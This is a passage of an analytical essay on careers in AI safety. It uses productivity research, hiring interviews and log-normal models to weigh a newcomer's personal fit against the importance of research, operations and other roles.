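Researchers' work also changes over their careers. For about 70% of the professors, the share of papers on which they were first author fell between their first three years and their next three, as they moved from doing research to supervising it. A strong early record is therefore mostly evidence of skill at hands-on research, while a later one is mostly evidence of skill at leading a group.

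### The people who leave

Averages by age can also mislead because weaker researchers tend to leave early. Suppose half of a group of new scientists write papers that get 40 citations and the other half write papers that get 10, for an average of 25. Ten years later, the weaker half have left and the stronger half write papers that get 30. The average has risen from 25 to 30, even though the scientists who stayed have got worse.

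Yu and colleagues found this effect in 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009. When they compared papers by scientists with different levels of experience, citations rose and then fell with experience. For last authors, who usually lead the laboratory, the peak came 11 to 15 years after their first publication. When they compared each scientist's later papers with her earlier ones, citations per paper fell from the start of her career. Last authors at the beginning of their careers received 14 more citations per paper than they could expect after 30 years, and first authors received 19 more. The average paper received about 29 citations.

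This decline is hard to measure. A scientist gets a year older every calendar year, so the effect of ageing is difficult to separate from changes in how much everybody cites. Yu and colleagues removed the differences between years before measuring the effect of experience, and acknowledge that this may also have removed some of the effect of ageing.

The decline also conflicts with the random-impact rule. In the Q model, a paper's citations equal a stable personal factor times luck. If luck varies as much as it does in that model, and a physicist's papers gradually lose 40% of their expected citations over her career, the first of her 28 papers would be almost three times as likely as the last to be her best. Sinatra and colleagues would surely have noticed that difference. Rising citation rates could have hidden a decline among the physicists, but *Tenure and Research Trajectories* adjusted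 citations for field and year and still found random timing outside the tenure sample. Biomedicine may differ from other fields.

The two studies agree more closely about people's best work. Yu and colleagues also looked at each scientist's most-cited paper in every five-year period. Citations to these top papers stayed roughly level from period to period for much of the career and fell only towards the end. Scientists published the most papers 21 to 25 years after their first, and the extra papers may have made up for the lower average by giving each scientist more chances of a highly cited one.

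Younger scientists did have one clear advantage in that they were quicker to use new ideas that later became important. Laboratory heads at the start of their careers used 0.24 more of these ideas per paper than those at the end, a large difference when the average paper used 0.33. This could matter in AI safety because methods change quickly and newcomers have no old ones to give up.

The senior researchers Ruth meets are the ones who stayed when others left, so they are better than the people they started with. If she compares her prospects with theirs, she will underestimate her fit for a first research job, because most of her rivals for it will be other newcomers.

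### How much the first papers reveal

If each of a researcher's papers is equally likely to be her best, a newcomer who has written five of an eventual 30 has a one in six chance of having written her best already. The typical level of her work becomes clear sooner. The table uses the spreads that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists and treats luck as independent from paper to paper.

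| Papers so far | Correlation between her average result and her personal factor (Q) | Citations to her best paper, as a multiple of her typical paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 7.6 |

A single paper is about as informative as a structured job interview. Five papers are much more informative, but they can still make a researcher look better or worse than they are. After three papers, about one in five researchers whose Q is one standard deviation above the middle would have a record that looks below average. If they all quit then, the field would lose a fifth of its strong newcomers.

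These correlations overstate how well a newcomer's later work can be predicted. They rely on ten-year citation counts, which don't yet exist for a newcomer's papers, and supervisors also contribute a lot to early papers. Hot streaks make a short record even less informative.

The last column shows how much writing more papers helps. Each doubling of the number of papers raises the citations to the best one by 30% to 40%, while total citations roughly double. If only a researcher's best paper matters, making every paper 35% better therefore helps about as much as writing twice as many. In a comparison by Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, and another 100 papers would raise the expected citations of the best one by only about 7. A physicist with a Q of 10 could expect about 250 citations for the best of her first 100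 papers.

This is a reason for Ruth to stay in research after a few disappointing papers, but not after twenty. By then her Q is fairly clear from her record, and if it is low, writing more papers won't make up for it.

### Short and long expectations

The value of a later peak depends on how long Ruth thinks her work will matter. Some people expect the decisive period of AI development, when safety work can still change how the most powerful systems turn out, to end within a few years. Others expect it to last decades or start much later.

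Suppose she can begin research now and produce one unit of work a year, or train for five years and then produce 1.5 units a year. If her work matters for the next 10 years, starting now gives 10 units and training gives 7.5. At 15 years the two are equal, and at 30 years training gives 37.5 units and starting now gives 30. If she could do research at half speed while training, as many PhD students do, the two would be equal at 10 years.

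The same reasoning applies to the choice between roles. In the next table, Ruth's fit for research starts at 0.7, rises steadily to 1.5 over ten years and then stays there. Her fit for operations is 1.9 throughout. The numbers are invented. In reality, her fit for operations would probably grow too, which would raise the ratios in the lower rows.

| Years in which her work matters | Average fit for research | Break-even ratio |
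|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.37 | 1.4 |

If Ruth expects to have only five years ahead of her, she should choose research only if it is more than 2.1 times as important as operations. If she expects 30 years, the threshold falls to 1.4 times. Having more time therefore favours research, where she has more room to improve, over operations, which she can already do well.

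Expecting to have little time doesn't rule out research, though. By the random-impact rule, a paper she writes in her second year is as likely to be her best as one she writes in her twentieth, but she gets fewer attempts. If a hot streak can begin at any point in a 20-year career, the chance that it begins in the first five years is only a little over one in five. Her expected output per year stays the same, but the result depends more on luck. Developers would also have to adopt her work quickly, since a result they adopt after ten years would come too late.

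Staying in the field matters more for a researcher who expects a long career, because she would lose most of her chances to produce her best work if she burned out after four years. She also loses proportionally less by spending a year trying a role that may not suit her.

Ruth may well be unsure which view is right. Suppose she thinks her work is equally likely to matter for 8 years or for 30. Starting research now then produces 19 units on average, and training first produces 21, even though training first would produce little more than half as much as starting now if her work matters for only 8 years. The 30-year case dominates the average because it includes more years of work.

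That calculation assumes that a year of work is worth the same in both cases. If a year is worth a little more than twice as much in the short case, the two plans are equally good, and if it is worth more than that, she should start now. A year could be worth more in the short case because fewer people would have time to enter the field, so each would do a larger share of the work. It could also be worth less, if there is too little time for anyone to turn a research result into a change in how developers build their systems.

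## How AI safety organisations judge people and roles

Nobody has measured output in AI safety jobs the way economists have measured it for life scientists or support workers. The most direct evidence comes from people who hire, fund and forecast in the field. Some compare researchers, which is relevant to personal fit, and others compare jobs, which is relevant to how important a role is.

### Estimates of research taste

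The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much better the best AI researchers are than typical ones. Its model includes "research taste", which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much value from each experiment.

In the model, a researcher three standard deviations above the median (about one in 700) has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. An earlier forecast by the project put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about threefold. If taste is log-normally distributed, the 3.7 ratio implies a spread (σ) of 0.44, and the top 1% would have 2.9 times the average taste. That is close to the ratio of 3.1 for Q, the stable personal factor in physicists' citations.

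Researchers also differ in how fast they complete experiments. If lasting differences in speed are as large among researchers as among programmers (a spread of 0.38), and speed is unrelated to taste, the top 1% would produce 4.0 times the average.

These numbers are judgements. The modellers say that only some values in their model rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Survey answers from 12 people suggest that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same amount near the top as in the middle, as it would on a log-normal curve. The result hardly changed whether the modellers assumed that the top researcher was the best of 100 or the best of 1,000, but they put little weight on so few answers.

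People can't observe a colleague's research taste directly, so they estimate it from her results and reputation, which depend partly on luck and her laboratory's resources. The estimates also concern research that makes AI more capable, and someone who can tell which experiment will improve a model may be much worse at telling which safety problem matters.

The model may understate what the best researchers contribute. It averages taste over everyone in a company, so the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of the total. One reader objected that these researchers probably contribute more, since they choose directions for other people. The modellers had planned to change the averaging but had not yet done so. Part of the extra contribution would come from seniority, so a newcomer with equally good taste couldn't expect to match it.

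### Pay and the gap between candidates

AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars to speed up progress, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026). Such pay reflects what a researcher is worth to a firm with vast computing resources, so it doesn't show that she produces far more than her colleagues. As with chief executives, a slightly better researcher is worth far more to a company that spends billions of dollars on experiments than to a small non-profit. A company may also pay extra to keep her from joining a competitor.

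Pay is a poor guide to the importance of roles, too. 80,000 Hours reports that the median technical job pays more than the median job in fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for AI safety and building the organisations they need). AI companies compete for the same technical staff, so safety organisations probably have to pay them more whether or not their work is more valuable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, notes that founding or leading a safety organisation often brings no more reward than technical research. In most other sectors, leaders earn more than the specialists below them.

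80,000 Hours says that talent is often "heavy-tailed", with top performers considerably more productive than their peers. It gives no figure, so the claim could mean that the top 1% produce 3 times the average or 20 times. The claim seems to rest on general research about productivity and conversations with people who hire, rather than on measurements of AI safety work.

80,000 Hours says there is often a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates for a job, because few applicants have what employers want and those few get several offers. Heavy-tailed productivity could produce such a gap, but so could a shortage of suitable applicants. With a spread of 0.5, the best of 100 suitable candidates is typically about 20% more productive than the second best. With the same spread but only five suitable candidates, the gap is about 40%.

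Employers also find it hard to judge candidates. MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. Some said that even a three-month fellowship project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

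### What "most needed" can mean

When an organisation says it most needs a certain kind of person, it may mean that the role is valuable on average, that the vacancy is hard to fill, or that one more person would add a lot. One of these can be true without the others. Running the payroll is valuable because a research group would soon stop working without it, but many accountants could do the job, and a second payroll officer would add almost nothing. The same group might search for a year for a press officer who understands machine learning, even though another researcher would help it more.

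The formula for choosing a role uses the average value of the people in it. That average is a good estimate of what Ruth would add only if one more person adds about as much as the existing ones do. Her contribution also depends on how hard the job is to fill, because she adds very little if an equally good candidate would otherwise take it.

### Whom employers want to hire

MATS had already studied hiring needs in 2024, when yams (a username), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes. Interviewees included senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. The resulting paper, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, describes three profiles of people employers wanted. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on established questions. Connectors develop new ideas about what to study. Amplifiers know enough about research to manage people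 and projects.

| Where people would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

A ranking like this partly reflects how many people employers want. In a discussion below the report, one of its authors said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Employers want more Iterators, but that doesn't make each one more valuable than a manager. The same author estimated that a manager makes it possible to hire 5 to 10 more Iterators. Crediting the manager with half of those Iterators' output makes her "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees.

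That estimate holds only if the organisation couldn't have hired those people without her. If it could have promoted one of its own researchers instead, she adds the research that person can continue doing, plus any difference in how well the two would manage. Still, a staff member on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, replied that management was the most important role the team was hiring for.

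Hiring plans also leave out organisations that don't exist yet. Most small safety organisations form around one Connector's ideas and then look for people to carry them out, so they rarely want another Connector. A reader compared asking these organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector could do a great deal of good by founding a new organisation, even if no existing one had a vacancy for her.

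In the late-2025 interviews, employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but a lack of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers limited the employers' growth. Suppose an organisation has 20 juniors and five senior researchers who can each supervise four. Another junior would get little guidance and might add little, while another supervisor would make room for four more juniors. If Ruth would need close supervision as a researcher, she could add much less than the average researcher does, even if research is the most important work in the field.

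MATS suggests that training people to set new research agendas may help more than training people to work on existing ones, although employers ask for the latter. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments.

John Teichman, who conducted all 23 interviews, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. When a reader asked how accurate the earlier report had been, MATS replied that it hadn't formally assessed this but thought the predictions had pointed in the right direction. The 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs. A hiring manager knows which vacancies are open now, but probably knows much less about what the field will need after Ruth has trained for five years.

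### The shortage of generalists

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), Topaz, agucova and Bates argue that the field's biggest shortage is of generalists rather than researchers. By generalists they mean people such as programme managers, operations staff, fieldbuilders and leaders of organisations. They draw on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

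Topaz and colleagues' main evidence is how hard the jobs are to fill. Research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five have the necessary competence, commitment and knowledge of AI safety. Topaz and colleagues explicitly avoid any strong claim that generalists have more impact than researchers. They do think that additional researchers bring smaller returns than before, especially outside the top 10%, but they offer no measurements to support this.

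They also point out that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 from programmes for other roles. By their own estimate, a few thousand people in the field do research and a few hundred do other work, so training programmes prepare people for the two groups in roughly their current proportions. The training figures are evidence of a shortage of generalists only if the field needs a larger share of them than it has now.

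Chris Clay likewise argued in 2025 that the field's training pipeline mainly produces researchers. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, he found that around 80% of the alumni of several technical and governance programmes went on to work in AI safety, though he gives several reasons to doubt the figure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether another researcher would add less than another manager.

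Several publications agree that generalists are scarce, but these sources aren't independent. Topaz and colleagues wrote their post partly to announce a residency for generalists. 80,000 Hours relies on training estimates from the two organisations behind that residency, Kairos and Constellation, and thanks Topaz for feedback. The review of published evidence also thanks Topaz, and its author warns that the review draws heavily on a few people and organisations, particularly MATS.

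*AI safety is maturing* (2026) is a more independent check, because its authors learned of the generalists post only while finishing their own. They approached about 20 organisations and used eight interviews or written replies, apparently from seven people, mostly in fieldbuilding and governance. They asked how organisations find generalists, how they judge fit, which roles are hardest to fill, and whether the field as a whole has a shortage. The last question may have encouraged people to agree, especially as the interviewers initially expected a narrow pipeline.

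The answers were nevertheless mixed. One person who matches candidates with jobs said about half the roles were close to operations. The leader of a small research organisation said hiring generalists wasn't among its main problems, because it had recently filled an operations post through a referral. Several people said the field had plenty of motivated juniors but lacked experienced professionals. Some thought that a competent senior person could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, but that professional judgement takes years to develop. A reader who had run an AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough.

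Experienced people do want to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up, reports 25 more interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. Some posts may therefore stay empty even though someone could do the work, because employers rely on personal contacts and have trouble judging outsiders' records. If Ruth is already known in the field, she may be able to fill a post that an equally capable stranger wouldn't be offered.

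### How much each role contributes

There is less evidence on how much good each role does than on vacancies. 80,000 Hours makes the most explicit attempt to estimate it, using the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot has seven staff, and nearly 1,000 of the people it has reached now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot accounts for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member.

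The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, each staff member would be responsible for 1.4 careers, which might be no better than if they did research themselves. Some of these people may also have completed a fellowship and received career advice. If each organisation claims a large share of the credit, the total can exceed one career per person.

80,000 Hours also cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, in which over 60% of several hundred people in the field said that a particular fieldbuilding project was among the main reasons for their choice of career. This suggests that past projects mattered, but a new course would compete with existing ones for some of the same students, so it would probably add less than the early courses did. 80,000 Hours says that leaders throughout the field broadly agree that fieldbuilding is among the most impactful work, but it doesn't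 say how many it asked. It is also a fieldbuilding organisation, so it has a reason to think well of such work.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers, who decide which projects receive donors' money, distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each handles $5 million to $10 million on average. But the money would exist without them, so a grantmaker's contribution is the improvement in how donors spend it. Someone who makes $5 million do 10% more good adds as much as a $500,000 donation.

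For policy work, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no current public information about what organisations need, and the most comprehensive account dates from 2023. The late-2025 MATS interviews included few people from governance, but identified a lack of candidates with both AI policy knowledge and direct government experience. For founders and leaders, the review found anecdotes but no systematic data.

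Ruth could ask the organisations she might join what they would do if she turned the job down and, separately, what they could achieve with one more researcher or one more operations manager. An employer with a second candidate ready may value the role highly and still lose little if Ruth goes elsewhere.

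## Calculating when better fit outweighs a more important role

Employers can't tell Ruth how many times more important research is than operations, so she has to estimate that herself. She can calculate the break-even ratio by dividing her fit for operations, the role she is better at, by her fit for research. Research is the better choice if her estimate is above that ratio.

The ratios below are calculated from a log-normal model of output, and nobody has measured them in AI safety jobs. They mostly use a spread (σ) of either 0.87, which matches the physicists' career citations, or 0.3, which is close to the value for ordinary jobs. Both come from Daniel and Todd's figures for the standard deviation of output as a fraction of the mean (c), converted with the log-normal formula σ² = ln(1 + c²). A c of 1.06 for citations gives a σ of 0.87, and a c of 0.318 for medium-complexity jobs gives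 0.31. For high-complexity jobs, such as attorney, σ is 0.45.

### When she knows where she would stand

Let z be Ruth's standing in a role, in standard deviations above the middle. Her output as a multiple of the average is

fit = exp(σz − σ²/2)

The first term compares her with the median person, whose z is 0. The second term changes the comparison to the mean, which is exp(σ²/2) times the median.

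At the 90th percentile, z is 1.28, so with σ at 0.87 her fit is exp(1.11 − 0.38), or 2.1. At the 99th percentile, z is 2.33 and her fit is 5.2. With σ at 0.3, her fit is 1.4 at the 90th percentile and 1.9 at the 99th. If she would be exactly average in research, these fit values are also her break-even ratios.

The 5.2 is for someone exactly at the 99th percentile, the lowest-ranked member of the top 1%. It is lower than the 7.3 from the physicists' citations because 7.3 is the average for the whole top 1%.

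Greater inequality in a role doesn't always raise the fit of someone with a high rank, because the people above her also pull up the average. On a log-normal curve, a person at the 90th percentile produces at most about 2.3 times the average, however heavy the tail is. If Ruth would be an average researcher and thinks research is three times as important as operations, she would have to be well inside the top 10% in operations for her better fit to outweigh that difference.

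### When she has only a forecast

Ruth hasn't done either job yet, so she has to replace her actual standing with a forecast. If the forecast correlates at r with the logarithm of output, the formula becomes

fit = exp(σrz − σ²r²/2)

Here z is her standing on the forecast. A z of 2.33 means that her forecast is better than 99% of people's, though her actual output may not be. The formula is the earlier one with rσ in place of σ. Influences on output that the forecast misses are as likely to help her as anyone else, so they raise her expected output and the average by the same factor and cancel out.

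Each cell of the table gives the break-even ratio at the 90th percentile and then at the 99th, for someone who would be average in the more important role.

| Spread in the role she is better at (σ) | Standing known | Forecast with r = 0.7 | Forecast with r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4, 1.9 | 1.3, 1.6 | 1.2, 1.3 |
| 0.45 | 1.6, 2.6 | 1.4, 2.0 | 1.2, 1.5 |
| 0.87 | 2.1, 5.2 | 1.8, 3.4 | 1.5, 2.1 |

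If r is 0.4, being at the 99th percentile justifies a ratio of only 1.3 in routine operations work, but 2.1 in a policy job where output is as unequal as citations.

Ruth should not account for uncertainty by putting her expected percentile into the first formula. With r at 0.4, someone forecast to be at the 90th percentile can expect to end up at about the 70th. Using the 70th percentile with σ at 0.87 would give a fit of only 1.08, when the correct figure is 1.5. Her expected percentile leaves out the chance that she does far better than expected, which adds more to her expected output than an equally large disappointment takes away.

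### How much to trust the forecast

Employers' tests reach an r of about 0.4 at best. In the table of hiring methods in 80,000 Hours' career guide, tests of job knowledge correlate with performance at 0.40, work samples at 0.33, unstructured interviews at 0.19 and years of experience at 0.07. The guide compares unstructured interviews to following one's gut. If Ruth's confidence about operations is a gut feeling as accurate as an unstructured interview, even ranking in the top 1% by that feeling gives her a fit of only 1.4 at a spread of 0.87.

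Older estimates were higher. Daniel and Todd report a 2016 analysis in which tests of general mental ability correlated at 0.65 with job performance, and adding an integrity test raised the figure to 0.78. Much of the disagreement is about how to correct for the narrow range of test scores among people who are hired. Employers only see how the people they hired perform, and most of them did well on the test, so the test looks less informative than it would be among all applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that earlier researchers overcorrected for this, and that the correlations are "considerably lower than previously thought".

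Psychologists disagree about how much to raise raw correlations. According to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of admissions tests, Sackett's group would raise them by 0% to 30%, while critics would raise them by 30% to over 70%.

An r of 0.7 seems plausible for someone who has already done some of the actual work. Programmers' speed on one task correlated at about that level with their long-run speed, and physicists' first five papers correlated about as strongly with their Q. But those figures show how well a sample of work reveals a stable trait, and a whole career also depends on things that change.

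Ruth may also have better evidence about one role than another. Suppose a friend's remark (r = 0.2) puts her at the 99th percentile for operations, and a six-month placement (r = 0.7) puts her at the 90th for policy. If both roles have a spread of 0.87, her expected fit is 1.5 in operations and 1.8 in policy, so she should prefer policy despite her lower percentile there. Daniel and Todd cite a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this problem. People who pick the highest forecast can do predictably worse, because an extreme forecast often comes from a large error in an unreliable source.

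### When her standing in the other role is unknown

Ruth has some reason to think she would be average at research. Someone else might have evidence only about operations and no idea how good a researcher she would be. If the same abilities help in both jobs, a good forecast for operations is also weak evidence about research. Her expected fit there depends on the cross-role correlation (ρ):

fit in the other role = exp(σρrz − σ²ρ²r²/2)

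The σ in this formula is the spread in the other role. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the upper end of the reasonable guesses for research and operations, r is 0.4, and both roles have a spread of 0.87. At the 90th percentile, her fit is 1.47 in operations and 1.23 in research, so the break-even ratio is 1.2. At the 99th, the fits are 2.11 and 1.48, so the ratio is 1.4. If ρ were 0.2, the ratio would be 1.3 at the 90th percentile and 1.8 at the 99th.

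If productivity is more unequal in research than in operations, promise in operations can even be a reason to choose research. Suppose the spread is 0.3 in operations and 0.87 in research. Someone at the 99th percentile on the operations forecast then has an expected fit of 1.31 in operations and 1.48 in research. She is probably a less exceptional researcher than operations manager, but her general ability makes a much bigger difference in research. She should choose research even if the two roles are equally important. This happens roughly whenever ρ times the spread in research exceeds the spread in operations.

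This example would apply to a student who has run a few events well and concludes from this alone that operations is where she would stand out, but it doesn't apply to Ruth, because she has separate evidence that she would be average at research.

### Which average she means

When Ruth says that she would be an average researcher, she may mean the median researcher, who produces 68% of the mean when the spread (σ) is 0.87. When σ is 0.3, the median researcher produces 96% of the mean, so it hardly matters whether she means the median or the mean.

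She can compare herself with the mean or the median, as long as she measures role importance the same way. If she divides the value of a research team's work by the number of researchers, she gets the value of the mean researcher and should compare herself with the mean. If she uses that figure but gives herself a fit of 1 for being typical, she overstates her output as a researcher by 46%.

If Ruth knew that she would be the median researcher, her break-even ratios would rise. With a spread of 0.87 in both roles, the ratio would rise from 2.1 to 3.0 if she were at the 90th percentile in operations, and from 5.2 to 7.6 if she were at the 99th.

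But she is unlikely to know this in advance. If a forecast with an r of 0.4 puts her at the median, her expected fit for research is 0.94, because she may still do much better than that. The difference between the mean and the median therefore matters much more to someone with a long research record than to someone applying for her first research job.

### Two claims about high ranks

80,000 Hours' example of options A and B assumes that the top 30% produce twice the average. That is about right at a spread of 0.87, where they produce 2.1 times the average, but not at 0.3, where they produce 1.4 times. Even at 0.87, output varies widely within the top 30%, and someone at the 70th percentile produces only 1.08 times the average.

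The example also assumes that she will be in the top 30%. With r at 0.4, someone forecast to be in the top 30% has a 47% chance of ending up there. At a spread of 0.87, the expected output of people with that forecast is 1.4 times the average, so option B is better only if option A is less than 1.4 times as important, instead of less than twice as important.

80,000 Hours claims that going from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply expected output several times. For that to be true, output would have to be much more unequal. At a spread of 0.87, going from the 80th to the 95th at most doubles expected output, and with an r of 0.4 multiplies it by only 1.3. Even a threefold gain would require the forecasts to have a spread of about 1.4. With an r of 0.7, output would then need a spread of almost 2, and the top 1% would produce about 35% of the total. That is far more unequal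 than the physicists' citations, though some other fields may be that unequal. Daniel and Todd's figures for *New York Times* bestsellers are even more extreme.

### What happens if she turns the job down

The calculations so far credit Ruth with everything she would produce. If someone else would do the job in her place, her contribution is only the difference between them:

contribution = role importance × (her fit − her substitute's fit)

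What Ruth adds by taking a job ranges from nothing, if an equally good substitute would otherwise take it, to her whole output, if the post would otherwise stay empty. The table shows how much this matters if her expected fit is 1.5 in operations and 1 in research. The middle columns give her contribution in units of an average person's output in that role.

| If she turns the job down | Added in operations | Added in research | Break-even ratio |
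|---|---|---|---|
| Both posts stay empty | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Operations stays empty, and an equal takes the research job | 1.5 | 0 | None, as operations is always better |
| An equal takes the operations job, and research stays empty | 0 | 1 | None, as research is always better |
| Substitutes with fits of 1 in operations and 0.8 in research | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

If substitutes would replace the same share of Ruth's output in both jobs, the ratio stays at 1.5. The last row gives a higher ratio because a substitute replaces 67% of her output in operations and 80% in research. Her contribution can also be negative. If she would be the median researcher at a spread of 0.87 and takes a post from someone with a fit of 1, research loses about 0.32 of an average researcher's output, even though her work is useful.

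The best applicant for a job can be hard to replace even when hundreds of people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated hiring rounds of different sizes. When ability followed a bell curve, the best applicant's lead over the second best shrank as the pool grew. When ability was log-normal, the result depended on the spread. The lead stayed the same at a spread of 0.4, but at higher spreads it widened as the pool grew, making the best applicant harder to replace.

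At a spread of 0.87, the best of 10 applicants typically leads the second best by about 1.0 times the average applicant's output, the best of 100 by 1.6 times and the best of 1,000 by 2.6 times. But the employer could identify the top two only by knowing everyone's true ability. If the employer's forecast has an r of 0.4, the spread of expected output falls to 0.35, below the point at which the lead starts to widen with more applicants. The first choice's expected lead is then about 0.3 times the average output, whether 10 people apply or 1,000. 80,000 Hours also found that errors of judgement shrink the gap. Having hundreds of rivals therefore gives Ruth little reason to think she is either irreplaceable or easy to replace.

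The number of vacancies matters too. In the same simulations, the difference between the tenth and eleventh best applicants was a twentieth of the difference between the best two. If Ruth gets the last of ten research posts, the person she displaces is probably almost as good as she is.

Employers' estimates fall between the two extremes. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of decision-makers in effective altruism what compensation would make up for losing a hire.

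| Average answer | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

By these averages, an organisation that gets its second choice loses about a third of the value of the hire. The median ratio between the two answers was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which puts the loss lower, at a fifth to a quarter. If Ruth is the first choice for operations and her fit is 1.5, she adds 0.3 to 0.5 by taking the job. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, and the answers typically ranged over a factor of 100 to 1,000. The organisations mostly worked on building the effective altruism community rather than on AI safety. Respondents also judged candidates by how they looked during hiring, so they may have overestimated the real difference.

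Ruth should also count what the substitute does next. Suppose the runner-up for the operations job would have had a fit of 1.3 there. If Ruth takes the job, the runner-up instead fills an otherwise empty post at an equally important organisation, with a fit of 1.2. Ruth then adds 1.5 − 1.3 + 1.2 = 1.4, nearly as much as the 1.5 she would add if she had no substitute. In a field with many vacancies, her contribution may therefore be close to her full output even when the employer has a good second choice.

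In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologises for sometimes presenting replaceability too simply, as if a person's direct work typically made almost no difference. It feared it had discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own. It now thinks the size of the effect is highly uncertain and varies from job to job.

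### Jobs in which people can do harm

A log-normal curve has no negative values, so none of these formulas can describe someone who does more harm than good, such as a policy adviser who persuades a government to pass a law that makes AI development more dangerous. Daniel and Todd found little data on harmful performance, because most measures of output can't fall below zero. But Todd looked at a cost-benefit analysis of about 370 American social policies and found a negative tail.

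Suppose an average policy adviser has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. The adviser's expected value is 9 − 5, or 4. Ruth is more careful and has only a 5% chance of doing harm, so her expected value is 9.5 − 2.5, or 7. Her fit is 7 / 4, or 1.75, although she succeeds only slightly more often than the average adviser.

If the harm is 100 units instead of 50, the average adviser's expected value is −1 and Ruth's is 4.5. Dividing Ruth's value by the average gives a fit of −4.5, which makes no sense for an adviser who is better than average. A person choosing between jobs can avoid this by estimating the value of their own work in each, in the same units, and comparing the two totals instead of multiplying importance by fit.

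The effect of replaceability also changes. If Ruth turns this job down, the field loses 5.5 units if an average adviser takes it, but only 4.5 if the post stays empty. Her taking the job is therefore worth more when someone is ready to replace her, because she keeps a worse adviser out.

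## Arguments for putting fit first and for putting importance first

Both sides agree that a person's impact is the importance of her role multiplied by her fit for it, but they disagree about what Ruth should do while she is unsure of both. She could shortlist important roles and take the one that suits her best, or she could start with the most important role and leave it only if she finds good evidence that she is unsuited to it.

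### Choosing by fit from a shortlist

80,000 Hours advises people to shortlist some high-impact paths and then choose between them by fit, looking especially for paths where they might excel.

Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* goes further. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Ngo thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field, which range from research and engineering to operations and politics, but he gives no figures. He could be right in hindsight about work where output is very unequal. If output varies as much as physicists' citations, someone at the 99th percentile produces 7.6 times as much as the median person. But if Ruth has only a forecast as good as an employer's best test, someone forecast to be at the 99th percentile can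 be expected to produce little more than twice as much as someone forecast to be at the median. So before she has tried the work, a great fit can outweigh only a modest difference in importance.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Coefficient Giving and now works at the AI company Anthropic, mainly doubts that anyone can rank the roles. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he advises people to collect options that could each plausibly be the best, then choose by fit and by their energy for the work. He thinks that beyond a certain point, estimates of impact are so noisy that they are less informative than people's own sense of where they would thrive. He also says he would have more opinions about impact if he were comparing specific jobs. His advice therefore applies to close contenders, and doesn't imply that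 research and operations are equally important.

In 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a collection of older interviews, Karnofsky asks whether the predictable differences between causes or paths are larger than the differences in how good a person will be at them. He answers "Usually not", though he allows that the two may be comparable. He suggests that people early in their careers choose an aptitude, meaning a kind of skill such as managing projects, doing research or communicating ideas. A project manager who develops her skills at an ordinary technology company can later use them at an AI developer.

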